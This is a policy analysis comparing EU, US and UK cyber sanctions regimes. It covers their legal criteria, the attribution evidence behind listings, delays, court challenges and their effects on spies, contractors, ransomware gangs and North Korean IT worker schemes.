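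A president could satisfy the law by choosing the four credit and investment penalties and the purchasing ban from the menu, without freezing any assets. Those penalties might badly hurt a large manufacturer, but they would hardly affect a hacking company with eight employees that had never wanted an American loan or a federal contract. Freezing that company's property and cutting off its bank transfers would do far more harm.

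The president can also waive the penalties in the national interest, provided Congress receives the reasons within 15 days. The law therefore puts more pressure on a president to act than the executive order does, but it does not guarantee a penalty. The law expires on 5 January 2030.

### The British regulations

The UK Government's *The Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* (2020) resemble the EU rules but are broader in several ways. They cover unauthorised access to systems and interference with systems or data, though they do not list interception separately. The activity must do at least one of these things:

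- undermine the integrity, prosperity or security of the UK or any other country;
- cause economic loss or harm commercial interests;
- undermine an international organisation, or a body that governs international sport or the internet;
- affect a significant number of people indiscriminately.

For the first three, an attack qualifies if it either caused the harm or was intended to, so failed attacks and unintended harm both count. The British rules do not require the attack to come from abroad. They also set no general "significant effect" threshold, so on paper a theft from one small company would qualify. They treat an attack on Brazil the same as one on Britain.

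To list someone, the UK foreign secretary needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the person is or has been involved in a cyber attack, or has one of several links to someone who is, such as working for them. Involvement includes help that could contribute to an attack and conduct that enables one. Because the regulations define "conduct" to include omissions, a negligent hosting company could face much the same argument under UK rules as under EU rules. The foreign secretary can impose an asset freeze and an immigration ban and, since 2024, can also disqualify a listed person from serving as a company director.

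Since April 2025 the foreign secretary has also been able to copy a similar listing by the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada if speed is in the public interest. At first, the foreign secretary does not need independent grounds for suspicion. The listing lasts 56 days and can be extended once for another 56. After that it lapses unless Britain has reasonable grounds of its own. This lets Britain freeze an account before the owner empties it, but a mistaken US listing could also lock someone out of their British bank account for nearly four months.

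### The three regimes compared

| | EU | US order, as amended | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Cyber-attack with a foreign link and a significant effect, or an attempt that could have had one | Activity from abroad that threatens US security, foreign policy or the economy and involves one of six harms; separate ground for unauthorised access | Unauthorised access or interference that causes, or in most cases is meant to cause, one of the listed harms |
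| **Need for intent** | None in the articles; the preamble recommends a focus on wilful attacks | Generally none; users of stolen information must know of the theft | None if the harm occurs |
| **Who can be listed** | People and bodies responsible, involved or associated, but not governments | Foreign persons responsible or complicit, their supporters, leaders and companies they control | People and organisations involved, those they control, and their agents, members and associates |
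| **Measures** | Asset freeze, ban on providing funds, travel ban | Asset freeze, ban on dealings, entry ban | Asset freeze, ban on serving as a director, immigration ban |
| **Who decides** | The Council, unanimously | The Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and secretary of state | The foreign secretary |

### One hospital, three regimes

Suppose a gang encrypts the records of a hospital in Ghent, Belgium. The hospital cancels 300 operations and refuses to pay, so the gang publishes 40,000 patient files. The programmer who wrote the ransomware lives in Russia. An American in Ohio broke into the network, and a hosting company in Dubai ignored six warnings about the gang.

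The attack easily meets the EU test. The gang gained access to a system and made its data inaccessible, it operated from outside the EU, and it disrupted health care for thousands of people. The Council could list both hackers as responsible. It has a precedent from June 2024, when it took measures for the first time against criminals who had used ransomware on essential services such as health and banking, according to the Council of the EU's *Cyber-attacks*. The hosting company is a harder case. The Council could argue that the company gave technical support by renting out the servers or facilitated the attack by leaving them running. The six warnings would be the Council's best evidence.

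Under the American order, ransomware against an ally's hospital is one of the six harms. But the Treasury must also find a threat to American security, foreign policy or the economy, which would be hard to show from an attack on a single hospital in Ghent. The case would be much stronger if the gang had also attacked hospitals in Texas. The Treasury could then list the programmer. It could also list the hosting company for providing services to the gang, without relying on an omission. It could not list the hacker in Ohio, whose case would go to the FBI. PAIPA would apply only if the gang had also stolen an American company's trade secrets, such as a drug formula from a clinical trial at the hospital.

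Britain could list all three on reasonable suspicion, because its rules also protect health care in other countries. If the EU listed them first, the foreign secretary could copy those listings and gather the evidence afterwards.

The result changes little if the hospital restores everything from backups before it cancels any operations, because all three regimes cover attempts. It also changes little if the gang was aiming at a bank and hit the hospital by accident. The attackers' location matters more. The EU could not use its cyber sanctions against a lone hacker in Ghent who did everything with Belgian equipment, but Britain could, as could the United States if it found a sufficient threat to its own interests. The EU would have little need for sanctions in that case, because the Belgian police could arrest the hacker.

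## Turning an attribution into a listing that survives review

Once a government has chosen a law, it has to show that a particular person meets that law's conditions. An intelligence agency may be sure who broke into a network, but its government has to convince other governments and sometimes a judge, who may ask for evidence that the agency wants to keep secret. The EU made its first cyber listings more than three years after WannaCry and NotPetya.

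### How a name gets onto the EU list

Under Decision 2019/797, a member state or the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, proposes a name for listing. The evidence file goes to the Horizontal Working Party on Cyber Issues, a committee of diplomats from all 27 states. According to *Attribution*, the working party and the Council's lawyers check whether the facts fit the legal criteria and whether the information is reliable. They always consult INTCEN, the EU's intelligence analysis unit, on reliability, though INTCEN depends largely on what national agencies send it. The member states' ambassadors then decide whether the case needs more investigation or can go to ministers.

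Ministers in the Council of the EU must agree to a listing unanimously. A single vote against blocks it, but an abstention does not. The Council then publishes each name in the EU's Official Journal, with identifying details and a statement of reasons. The sanctions can start immediately. For example, *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/2546* amended the cyber list on 16 November 2026 and took effect the same day.

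The listings must also be renewed unanimously every year, so a government that agreed to a listing can withdraw its support a year later, or refuse to renew the whole list until the others drop one name.

### Why states keep evidence back

Sharing intelligence with 26 other governments can reveal how a state obtained it. In 2014 Dutch intelligence hacked into a Russian group's network and gained access to security cameras in the building where the hackers worked, according to media reports cited in *Attribution*. If the Dutch had put the footage in an EU evidence file, a single leak could have ended their access to the cameras. A listed person may also challenge the listing in court, where the Council generally has to disclose the evidence it relies on.

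Many states have little information to share. Ivan (2019), in *Responding to cyberattacks*, found that only some member states had the intelligence and technical skills to attribute attacks properly, mainly the largest and a few others such as the Netherlands and Sweden. Companies that are attacked also often avoid reporting it because they fear for their reputation.

Governments therefore fall back on public material, such as American indictments and security companies' reports. States without strong intelligence services can check this material, and lawyers can show it to a judge. German investigators looking into the 2015 hack of their parliament, the Bundestag, used information that American authorities had published about the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails. The security firm ThreatConnect found that the attackers had used the same digital certificate in both attacks.

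But the EU then depends on other people's choices about whom to expose. Public sources can also make a case look stronger than it is. If five governments rely on the same American report, their agreement adds no further evidence.

### The American route

In the United States, OFAC officials collect the evidence in an internal administrative record, which may combine press articles, company research and classified intelligence. Government lawyers review the record. No other country has to agree to the listing. The public usually sees only a press release that summarises the reasons.

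Prosecutors have often already gathered much of the evidence. The case against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer accused over WannaCry, drew on about 1,000 email and social media accounts. The Justice Department announced the charges on 6 September 2018, and the Treasury listed Park and a company called Chosun Expo the same day. But the Treasury does not have to wait for charges. It imposed its NotPetya sanctions in March 2018, more than two and a half years before the charges against the six GRU officers.

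### The EU's first listings

On 30 July 2020 the EU listed six people and three organisations over four operations. Two were WannaCry and NotPetya. In a third, Operation Cloud Hopper, hackers broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and moved from there into the clients' networks to steal commercial secrets. The fourth was the failed attempt on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) gives these grounds:

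| Operation | Listed | Main stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Chosun Expo, a North Korean company | Supported and facilitated the attack; linked to the Lazarus Group through accounts used in its attacks |
| NotPetya | GRU Unit 74455 | Responsible for the attack; plays an active role in Sandworm, the hacking group that carried it out |
| Cloud Hopper | Gao Qiang | Linked to the servers that the hacking group APT10 used to control its attacks; worked for Huaying Haitai |
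| Cloud Hopper | Zhang Shilong | Developed and tested malware for APT10; worked for Huaying Haitai |
| Cloud Hopper | Huaying Haitai, a Chinese company | Supported and facilitated the operation; employed Gao and Zhang |
| OPCW | Alexey Minin, Aleksei Morenets, Evgenii Serebriakov and Oleg Sotnikov | Belonged to a GRU team that tried to break into the OPCW's Wi-Fi network in April 2018 |

The OPCW entries are by far the most specific. They give each man's role and passport number, the team's aim, and who stopped it. The Council could be this precise because the Dutch had caught the four men in the act. *Attribution* recounts that Dutch military intelligence had watched them since they landed in Amsterdam, reportedly after a British tip-off. It intervened when they parked next to the OPCW building in a hire car containing a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. Call records on their phones led to GRU headquarters,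 and they had kept their taxi receipts.

The Cloud Hopper entries partly depend on one another. The Council's reasons describe Gao and Zhang as associated with each other and with Huaying Haitai, and the company as associated with both men because it employed them. The Council also claims that all three have links to APT10, but it states only that the company "can be linked" to the group. If the evidence against the two men failed, little would remain of the case against their employer. The EU did not explain why it listed Zhang and Gao when US prosecutors had charged Zhang and Zhu Hua.

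The EU named no individuals for WannaCry or NotPetya, although the United States had charged Park almost two years earlier. The NotPetya entry contains no explanation of how Unit 74455 is linked to Sandworm.

### What was wrong with the attributions

*Attribution*, by Annegret Bendiek and Matthias Schulze, examines these four cases and the Bundestag hack, in which intruders copied at least 16 gigabytes of data and reached computers in Chancellor Angela Merkel's office. On 22 October 2020 the EU listed GRU Unit 26165, its officer Dmitry Badin and the head of the GRU, Igor Kostyukov.

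Bendiek and Schulze mainly criticise the EU for publishing little evidence compared with American prosecutors, security companies and the Dutch government. The public case on Cloud Hopper rested partly on internet addresses in the Chinese city of Tianjin and on hacking that followed Chinese office hours. They class such clues as circumstantial and rate taxi receipts and phone records much higher. They also found no common scale for confidence in an attribution. The German government was almost certain about the group behind the Bundestag hack, while American and British agencies were at first only moderately confident about WannaCry.

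They also question the choice of cases. The Bundestag hack looks like ordinary espionage, since the hackers never published what they stole. The EU listed people for it but not for the 2017 leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, which was a much clearer attempt to influence an election. The EU also used the same kinds of sanctions for espionage as for NotPetya, which was far more destructive.

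Bendiek and Schulze add that the Russian officers were already under identical EU sanctions. This was true of Kostyukov. The EU had listed him in January 2019 over the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, so his second listing froze no additional assets.

Some of these are policy faults that would not matter in court. A judge asks whether the listed person meets the legal criteria, and that person cannot escape the listing by arguing that the Council should have listed somebody else too. The articles of the Decision also do not require proof of malicious intent, although Bendiek and Schulze say that the EU has to prove it. The thin reasons are a more serious problem, because a listed person can challenge them directly.

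Technical and legal categories match only loosely, even in the best-documented case, the OPCW operation. *Cyber Sanctions* (Bendiek and Schulze, 2021) includes a table that checks each case against the EU's criteria. The table classes the operation as intercepting data but not as gaining access to a system, while the Council described it as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a network. The difference is harmless here because either description would meet the criteria.

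### How long it took, and what delay does to deterrence

| Attack | US listing | Delay | EU listing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 6 September 2018 | 482 days (16 months) | 30 July 2020 | 1,175 days (39 months) |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | 15 March 2018 | 261 days (9 months) | 30 July 2020 | 1,129 days (37 months) |

The EU took more than twice as long as the United States to impose sanctions over WannaCry, and more than four times as long over NotPetya. The NotPetya comparison slightly overstates the US lead, because the United States had already sanctioned the GRU in December 2016, so its new sanctions added less than a first listing would have. The EU's listings over the Bundestag hack came almost five and a half years after the attack.

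Most of the EU's delay in responding to WannaCry and NotPetya came from its lack of a cyber sanctions law, not from problems with evidence or voting. The EU adopted one on 17 May 2019, 735 days after WannaCry and 689 days after NotPetya. The Council then took another 440 days to list anyone. Weak evidence cannot fully explain those 440 days, because the Council took just as long to list the four men whom the Dutch had caught in The Hague. It may have wanted to announce all the cases together.

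The EU can now blame an attacker faster. B.T.'s *EU og Storbritannien giver Rusland ansvar for cyberangreb i Europa* (2026) reports that on 13 July 2026 the EU joined Britain in blaming a unit of Russia's FSB security service for a failed attack on the Polish power grid. The announcement came about six and a half months after the attack, which could have left 500,000 people without electricity in midwinter. However, Naharnet's *EU hits Russia with sanctions over cyber attacks* (2026) reports that the sanctions announced that day also concerned a spying network that the EU said had been active since 2010.

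Delay weakens deterrence, and an extra term in the earlier condition for when an attack pays shows by how much:

G > p × C / (1 + r)^t

Here t is the number of years before the listing and r is the rate at which the attacker discounts the future. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of being listed meant an expected loss of $300,000 for a criminal who stood to gain $200,000. If the criminal also discounts future losses by 20% a year, another invented figure, the American delay over WannaCry reduces the expected loss to about $236,000, which is still enough to deter. The EU's delay reduces it to about $167,000, which is less than the criminal stands to gain.

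The real effect is probably larger, because three years also gives a target time to sell a flat or empty an account. Delay hardly matters to a salaried officer with no money abroad, who would lose very little anyway, but it does weaken the public signal. By the time the EU listed Unit 74455 over NotPetya, Britain and the United States had already blamed it for another operation, in Georgia.

A government that hurries may accuse the wrong people, as the early suspicion of Islamic State in the TV5 Monde attack shows. But governments could avoid much of the delay without lowering their standards of proof, since the evidence in the OPCW case was public by October 2018.

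### What a listed person can contest

People on the EU list can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul their listing. *Euro Asia Cargo Private Ltd v Council of the European Union* (2026), a case about trade restrictions, contains the typical arguments that the Council failed to hear the company, gave inadequate reasons, misjudged the facts or interfered with the company's freedom to do business.

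The first argument rarely helps against an initial asset freeze. The Russian telecoms company MegaFon complained that the Council had not warned it before listing it in 2023. EUobserver reported that the judges replied that a warning would let targets move their money out of the EU. A target can still respond after the listing.

The argument about facts is more promising. In the Kadi case of 2013, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that at least one of the stated reasons must have a sufficiently solid factual basis, and that the authorities must prove it. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the court looks at the evidence the Council had when it made its decision, so the Council cannot make up for weak evidence by gathering more once somebody sues. The court has a special procedure for secret material, but a reason based on intelligence that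 no state will release is likely to fail.

No court has tested the evidence behind an EU cyber listing, so the best guide is the case law on Russia sanctions. In September 2025 the General Court ruled for the Russian businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy. Euronews (2025) reported that the judges found that executive posts he had held a year before the sanctions decisions did not show that he was supporting the Russian government. By contrast, the Court of Justice of the EU announced that Positive Group, a Russian cybersecurity company, had lost its case. The EU had listed it because it held a licence administered by the FSB.

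These cases suggest that cyber listings are safest when they rest on facts that are easy to prove and will not change. A licence is easy to prove, while a link to a hacking group may rest on technical clues that an expert witness can dispute. Responsibility for NotPetya will not change, but Gao's listing depends partly on his job at Huaying Haitai, so the Council would need to check at each renewal whether that association still exists.

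American courts defer more to the government. They ask whether the Treasury acted arbitrarily or without substantial evidence, and they give it extra leeway on national security. A judge may read classified parts of the record in private, so the listed person may never see the most damaging evidence. Foreigners with no property or other ties in the United States struggle to claim constitutional rights there. The Treasury lost a major case in 2024 over the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, but the dispute was about what the law allowed it to block, not the strength of its evidence.

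Nobody on the EU's cyber sanctions list appears to have challenged a listing in court, and no court appears to have annulled one. This is only weak evidence that the listings are sound. A GRU officer with no European assets would gain almost nothing by winning, and could hardly argue the facts without discussing secret work. A company with European customers would have far more reason to sue.

### Getting off the list

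A person on the EU list can send the Council comments or new evidence without going to court, and the Council must then review the listing. The Council can also drop a name at the annual renewal. Anyone who sues must file within about two months. In March 2026 the General Court dismissed Xavier Moreau's challenge to his listing under the EU's regime against Russian hybrid threats because he filed it too late (Lester, 2026, *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*).

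Even after a person wins in court, the Council can list them again for different reasons. Pumpyanskiy's lawyers told Euronews that relisting their client on essentially the same record, after three annulments, would raise serious concerns about the rule of law. They were speaking for a client, but the concern is fair, because a judgment against the Council has little practical value if the Council can simply repeat the listing.

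In the United States, a listed person can petition OFAC to reconsider and may argue that OFAC got the facts wrong or that circumstances have changed, for instance because a company has removed a listed owner. OFAC has no fixed deadline for answering. An American listing has no annual expiry date, so it stays in place until the Treasury removes it or a court strikes it down.

### Should one state be able to block a listing?

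*Attribution* recommends that the EU adopt cyber sanctions by qualified majority, to make decisions faster and remove the veto. Lausberg (2026), in *Cyber sanctions*, suggests considering both majority voting and "coalitions of the willing", in which some states act without the rest. The EU treaty already allows majority votes on some foreign policy decisions. If the High Representative proposed a listing, 15 of the 27 states would be enough, provided they represented 65% of the EU's population. A state could still object for vital reasons of national policy. But the Council would first have to vote unanimously to change the cyber regime's own voting rule.

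Supporters of unanimity can cite Ivan's argument that EU states are more credible and deter attackers better when they act together. The evidence for this is mixed, because governments that vote for sanctions do not always back them publicly. According to *Attribution*, only six of the 27 governments publicly reaffirmed the 2020 sanctions against Russia.

A better argument for unanimity is that it gives states with good intelligence a reason to share it. At present, a government with doubts can withhold its vote until it sees more evidence. Under majority voting, an outvoted government would have to freeze someone's property, and perhaps face retaliation from Russia or China, because of intelligence that other states may have refused to show it. But the veto also lets any state block a listing for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a gas contract, and the other governments may not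 be able to tell whether its doubts are real.

A hacker could evade sanctions imposed only by a coalition of the willing within the EU. If 20 states froze the hacker's accounts and seven did not, the hacker could bank in one of the seven. A travel ban would also be hard to enforce, since people can cross most borders inside the EU without showing a passport.

Shared attribution would address more of the problem than majority voting. Bendiek and Schulze propose a common probability scale, more technical and legal staff for the EU's diplomatic service, and a database of past attacks, suspects and damage. Lausberg wants Europe to build up its own cyber threat intelligence to depend less on others. None of this requires states to hand over their most sensitive sources, and a common scale would cost almost nothing. Majority voting would help most in a case like the OPCW attempt, where the evidence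 is already public and only a decision is missing. It would do little in a case like Cloud Hopper, where the reasons given were thin and a faster vote would not have improved them.

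## Choosing whom to list and enforcing the listing

By the time a government can prove who carried out an attack, it usually knows of several people and organisations it could list. An officer may have ordered the operation, a company may have employed the programmers, and a hosting company may have rented them the servers. The evidence may be strongest against the officer, but the hosting company has more to lose because it needs customers, suppliers and a bank. The choice should depend on what sanctions can take from each target and how easily the target could replace it.

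### The record so far

The United States has sanctioned far more people and organisations over hacking than the EU has. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 311 cyber-related designations by the US Treasury between 2012 and April 2021. The yearly number rose from 15 in 2012 to 90 in 2020. Of the 311 designations, 141 were of Russian targets, 112 Iranian and 18 North Korean.

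Many of these designations relied on laws other than the cyber sanctions order. The Treasury used that order for only 19% of the Iranian targets and for none of the North Korean ones. CNAS suggests this may be because, under a law aimed at one country, the Treasury only has to link the target to a government body already on the list, which is much easier than linking it to a particular attack.

Two American actions in 2026 listed 16 names in total, more than in all of 2012. In August the Treasury listed five people over Iranian hacking (Starks, 2026, *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of 'economic D-Day'*). In October it listed ten people and one organisation over North Korean fraud (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*).

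The EU's list is short enough to give in full below. The dates and most of the numbers come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the last total is the July figures plus the November listing.

| Date | Added to the EU cyber list | Total afterwards | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2020 | 8 people, 4 organisations | 8 people, 4 organisations | The first listings, over WannaCry, NotPetya and other operations |
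| 24 June 2024 | 6 people | 14 people, 4 organisations | Members of the hacking groups Callisto, Armageddon and Wizard Spider |
| 27 January 2025 | 3 people | 17 people, 4 organisations | Officers of GRU Unit 29155 |
| 16 March 2026 | 2 people, 3 organisations | 19 people, 7 organisations | Mainly Chinese and Iranian hacking companies |
| 13 July 2026 | 8 people, 4 organisations | 27 people, 11 organisations | Russian hackers, malware developers, hosting firms and a GRU front company |
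| 16 November 2026 | 1 organisation | 27 people, 12 organisations | The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) |

The EU added no names to its cyber sanctions list for 44 months after October 2020. In 2026 it added 18, almost as many as the 21 it had added in all earlier years.

Counting only the names on the EU's cyber list misses some of its sanctions against hackers. Official announcements put the number of people sanctioned in July 2026 at nine, but only eight joined the cyber list, according to *Cyber-Attacks Regime*, a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. The EU listed the ninth, senior GRU officer Ivan Kasyanenko, under its separate regime against Russian hybrid threats, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026). The difference was much larger in November, when the EU added 31 names to the hybrid threats list and only NoName057(16)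 to the cyber list, according to Martin's *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (2026). Most of the 31 worked in propaganda rather than hacking.

### The joint package of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the EU and Britain imposed their first simultaneous sanctions under their cyber regimes. According to the law firm Willkie's summary, *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026), Britain listed 24 people and organisations, including three GRU leaders, people associated with the malware Lumma Stealer, and people linked to Rybar, a Russian media company that Britain accused of interfering in elections.

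Governments can make it harder for a target to move its money out of reach by listing it at the same time. If only the EU lists a hosting company, its owner can move the company's money from Frankfurt to London. A simultaneous UK listing blocks the company's money in both places before the owner has any warning.

*EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem* (Stan, 2026) described the package as a deliberate shift from individual hacking groups to the network of spies, criminals, activists and companies around them. The package was broader than anything the EU had done before, although in 2020 the EU had already listed two companies for helping hackers. The EU publicly blamed Centre 16, a unit of the FSB, for spying and sabotage, but did not include it among the four organisations it listed that day.

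### Intelligence officers

A listing can restrict an intelligence officer's foreign travel and use of foreign property, but most officers can adapt by staying at home. Their employer has no reason to dismiss them just because a foreign government has published their names.

Listing a unit's members may do little to disrupt its work, as GRU Unit 29155 shows. In January 2025 the EU listed three of its officers over attacks on Estonia in 2020, in which hackers took business secrets and health records, according to EUbusiness. In December 2025 the EU listed more members of the unit under the hybrid threats regime. In July 2026 it listed a company called Impuls, which the Council said "provides technical and material support" to the unit's attacks. The EU still considered the unit active enough to sanction its suppliers eighteen months after the first cyber listings.

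Britain went higher up the chain of command in July 2026, listing the GRU leaders Vyacheslav Stafeyev and Ivan Senin along with Kasyanenko. Senior officers may have more foreign property and travel to lose than junior hackers. Listing them also places the blame on the people who give the orders, which is a useful signal even if the freeze blocks no money.

### State agencies

Freezing a spy agency's assets achieves little because the agency seldom keeps money in foreign banks. But it does buy equipment, and a listing makes it illegal for companies in the sanctioning country to supply the agency. The agency can respond by buying through intermediaries.

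The United States listed the FSB in December 2016. By 2021 it had sanctioned or indicted more than 50 people and organisations linked to the agency, CNAS found. Two of them, Divetechnoservices and Okeanos, had allegedly supplied diving technology that helped the FSB to monitor undersea communications cables. Those listings led to further sanctions on companies and people who had helped to evade them. Each new intermediary presumably takes the FSB time to find and charges it a commission, but the CNAS study doesn't show that the FSB had to do without the equipment.

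Listing an agency also makes it easier to list its contractors later. But these later listings send a weaker public signal, because a reader of the announcement may learn that a contractor worked for Iranian intelligence without learning what it did wrong.

### Front companies and contractors

Sanctions threaten a contractor more than they threaten a front company. A front company exists to hide an agency's involvement, and if it loses its bank account, the agency can register another under a new name. A contractor is a real business that may have other customers and may have spent years building up its staff, reputation and sales.

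Impuls looks like a front company. Its owner, Yevgeny Bashev, belongs to the GRU, and Britain said the company recruited hackers from Russian universities, according to WSLS's *EU targets Russian intelligence officers accused of running a yearslong cyber spying* (2026). The listing might deter students who hope to work abroad. That is probably its most useful effect, because the GRU could recruit through another company but would still have to persuade those students.

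Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, is closer to an ordinary contractor. The United States listed it in January 2025 for links to a hacking group called Flax Typhoon. The EU followed in March 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *EU sanctions Chinese and Iranian actors over cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). In the 14 months between the two listings, European customers could still deal with the company if no American was involved. The EU's listing came years after the conduct it punished, the company's alleged support for the hackers in 2022 and 2023.

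The same EU decision covered Anxun Information Technology, another Chinese company, and Emennet Pasargad, an Iranian one. The French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026) blames Emennet Pasargad for attacks on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo and the Paris Olympics, and describes the sanctioned companies as a private industry that equips attackers.

The Mabna Institute in Tehran has been under American sanctions the longest. The Treasury first listed people connected with it in 2018, including Behzad Mesri. In August 2026 it described Mesri as a leader of a group that had stolen data from American energy companies, defence contractors and hospitals since at least late 2023. The sanctions had evidently not stopped his involvement in hacking. The new listings covered three alleged hackers, another leader and a person accused of receiving or using stolen business information.

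The Treasury also said that some members of the group put their own profits ahead of their work for Iran's intelligence ministry and hacked Iranian companies. Such hackers may have savings abroad, so an asset freeze could hurt them more than a salaried officer. But the Treasury announced these listings during a war with Iran, as part of a huge economic package, and Starks reported doubts about whether the sanctions would change any behaviour. If the hackers stop, it will be hard to tell whether the listing, the war or the criminal charges stopped them.

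### North Korea's hidden employees

North Korea uses IT workers as fronts, sending them abroad or having them work remotely under stolen or invented identities. American companies hire them in good faith, and the state takes most of their wages. The Treasury says the schemes raise hundreds of millions of dollars for weapons programmes, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker* (2026). Some workers also steal data from their employers or install malware.

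Listing the workers by name does little when they apply for jobs under other people's names, because an employer who checks the applicant against the sanctions list will find no match. The Treasury therefore concentrates on the managers and on the people who turn the wages into money that North Korea can spend.

The October 2026 action included two Russians, Ilya Boykov and Vitold Obertas. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that each allegedly laundered about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean shell company called Amnokgang, but Newsroom America gives nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency and $1.25 million in other currency for Obertas. Either way, the two men handled a small part of the total, and other launderers could take over.

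Amnokgang had been on the American list since March. Boykov allegedly also helped Alis, a company listed in 2024, and one of the new targets was a senior Alis employee who led a group of workers in Russia. Alis therefore still had people and financial help abroad two years after its listing. The listing may still have raised Alis's costs by forcing it to pay launderers for services that a bank would have provided more cheaply. The Korea Times' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026) adds that Australia and the EU imposed sanctions related to North Korea in the same month.

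### Criminal gangs

A ransomware gang is much more exposed to sanctions than an intelligence agency because it depends on payments from its victims. Even if the gang keeps no money in Europe or America, its victims are there, and listing the gang makes it risky for them to pay.

The best evidence on how listing and enforcement work comes from a February 2025 workshop at RUSI, a London defence think tank. The 35 participants included officials, lawyers, firms that respond to attacks and brokers who arrange ransom payments. *UK's Ransomware Sanctions* (MacColl, 2025) reports their views without naming them. The participants had first-hand knowledge of the field, but some had an interest in presenting their own conduct favourably.

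Many gangs sell ransomware as a service. An operator writes the software and runs the servers, and affiliates use them to attack victims in return for a share of the ransom. In one case described at the workshop, the affiliate kept 80% and the operator took 20%. Because the operator takes a share of each ransom, listing the operator affects every affiliate, and affiliates have a reason to move to a service whose operator is not listed.

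Evil Corp is the classic example of a gang adapting to sanctions. This Russian gang stole banking passwords with malware called Dridex, and the United States listed it and its leader, Maksim Yakubets, in December 2019. The gang then released ransomware under a series of new names, including WastedLocker, Hades and PayloadBIN, so that victims would not recognise whom they were paying. Its members later stopped running their own ransomware operations and became affiliates of other gangs.

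According to MacColl, it is unclear whether this change greatly reduced Evil Corp's income. It must have cost the group some money, because a gang that runs its own ransomware keeps the whole ransom, while an affiliate on the terms above gives up a fifth of it. Gangs may also be reluctant to accept members of Evil Corp, because their presence could make the whole gang too risky to pay. But the change also made Evil Corp harder to recognise, since a victim who saw another gang's name on the ransom note had less reason to suspect a sanctioned recipient.

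Britain and the United States jointly listed seven members of the Conti and Trickbot gang in February 2023. The gang had attacked at least 149 people and businesses in Britain. One workshop participant thought the listings had made the gang's members less willing to take part in high-profile attacks. Another argued that the leading figures in Conti, Evil Corp and LockBit had never recovered their influence. Both opinions are informed, but a criminal who seems to have lost influence may be working under a name that investigators have not yet discovered.

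The EU has been slower to act against such criminals. It listed Vitaly Kovalev, one of the seven, only in July 2026, more than three years later. Participants at the workshop thought the EU saw cyber sanctions more as a response to disinformation than to ransomware. That view was already a little unfair in 2025, because the EU had listed ransomware criminals in 2024, and it is harder to defend after the July 2026 package.

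The EU has also begun to list groups of political hackers who do not demand ransoms. In July 2026 it listed Z-Pentest, which had attacked a Danish water company in 2024, along with the group's leader and its chief hacker. In November it listed NoName057(16), which disrupts websites by flooding them with traffic. Listing a group makes it illegal to send it money from the EU. But a loose online group has no bank account of its own, so an asset freeze will have little effect unless authorities can also identify its members.

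### What did the damage to LockBit?

An international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency broke into the systems of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware gangs. On 20 February 2024, visitors to LockBit's website found a notice that the police now controlled it (Crooke, 2025, *Crackdowns and takedowns*). In May 2024, Britain, the United States and Australia named LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, and imposed sanctions on him. Payments to LockBit then fell by 79% in the second half of the year, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis cited by MacColl.

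It is tempting to credit the sanctions with this fall, but both measures came before it. A simple way to see the problem is to write the gang's income as

R = N × s × m

where N is the number of victims, s is the share of them who pay and m is the average payment. Seizing servers mainly reduces N, because the gang cannot attack as many people. Sanctions mainly reduce s, because victims are afraid to pay. Suppose the average payment stays the same, the number of victims falls by 70% and the share who pay falls by 30%. Income falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 of its earlier level, a drop of 79%. If the number of victims falls by 30% and the share who pay by 70%, the drop is also 79%. The Chainalysis figure fits both cases equally well, although the police operation would deserve most of the credit in one and the sanctions might in the other.

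Even separate figures for N and s would not isolate the effect of the sanctions. The police announced that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete after victims paid, which gave later victims a good reason not to pay that was unrelated to sanctions. The listing itself may have reduced the number of attacks by driving affiliates away.

A better test would compare gangs that faced only one of the two measures. Evil Corp comes close, because its 2019 listing came with criminal charges but no seizure of its ransomware servers, and it went on attacking under other names. LockBit's activity fell more steeply, which suggests that the police operation caused much of the decline, although two gangs are far too few to prove it.

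In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose judging such measures by their severity, scope, duration, whether the gang can reverse them, and what they signal. By these standards, seizing servers and listing individuals complement each other. A seizure does severe harm at once but the gang can rent new servers, whereas a listing works more slowly but Khoroshev cannot undo it by changing equipment. Participants at the RUSI workshop said that if governments design the measures to work together, it may not matter much which measure had which effect. That is reasonable for a police force planning its next operation, but less helpful to a government that can impose sanctions and cannot seize the servers.

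Some participants thought sanctions had helped to replace large gangs with smaller groups and lone attackers, who are less likely to supply working decryption tools and more willing to use aggressive threats. Negotiators also know less about how these newcomers behave. The benefit to victims can therefore be smaller than a fall in payments to one famous gang suggests.

### Hosting firms and exploit brokers

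Enablers serve many attackers, so listing one enabler can disrupt several gangs. They also need to trade with strangers, which makes it harder for them to hide.

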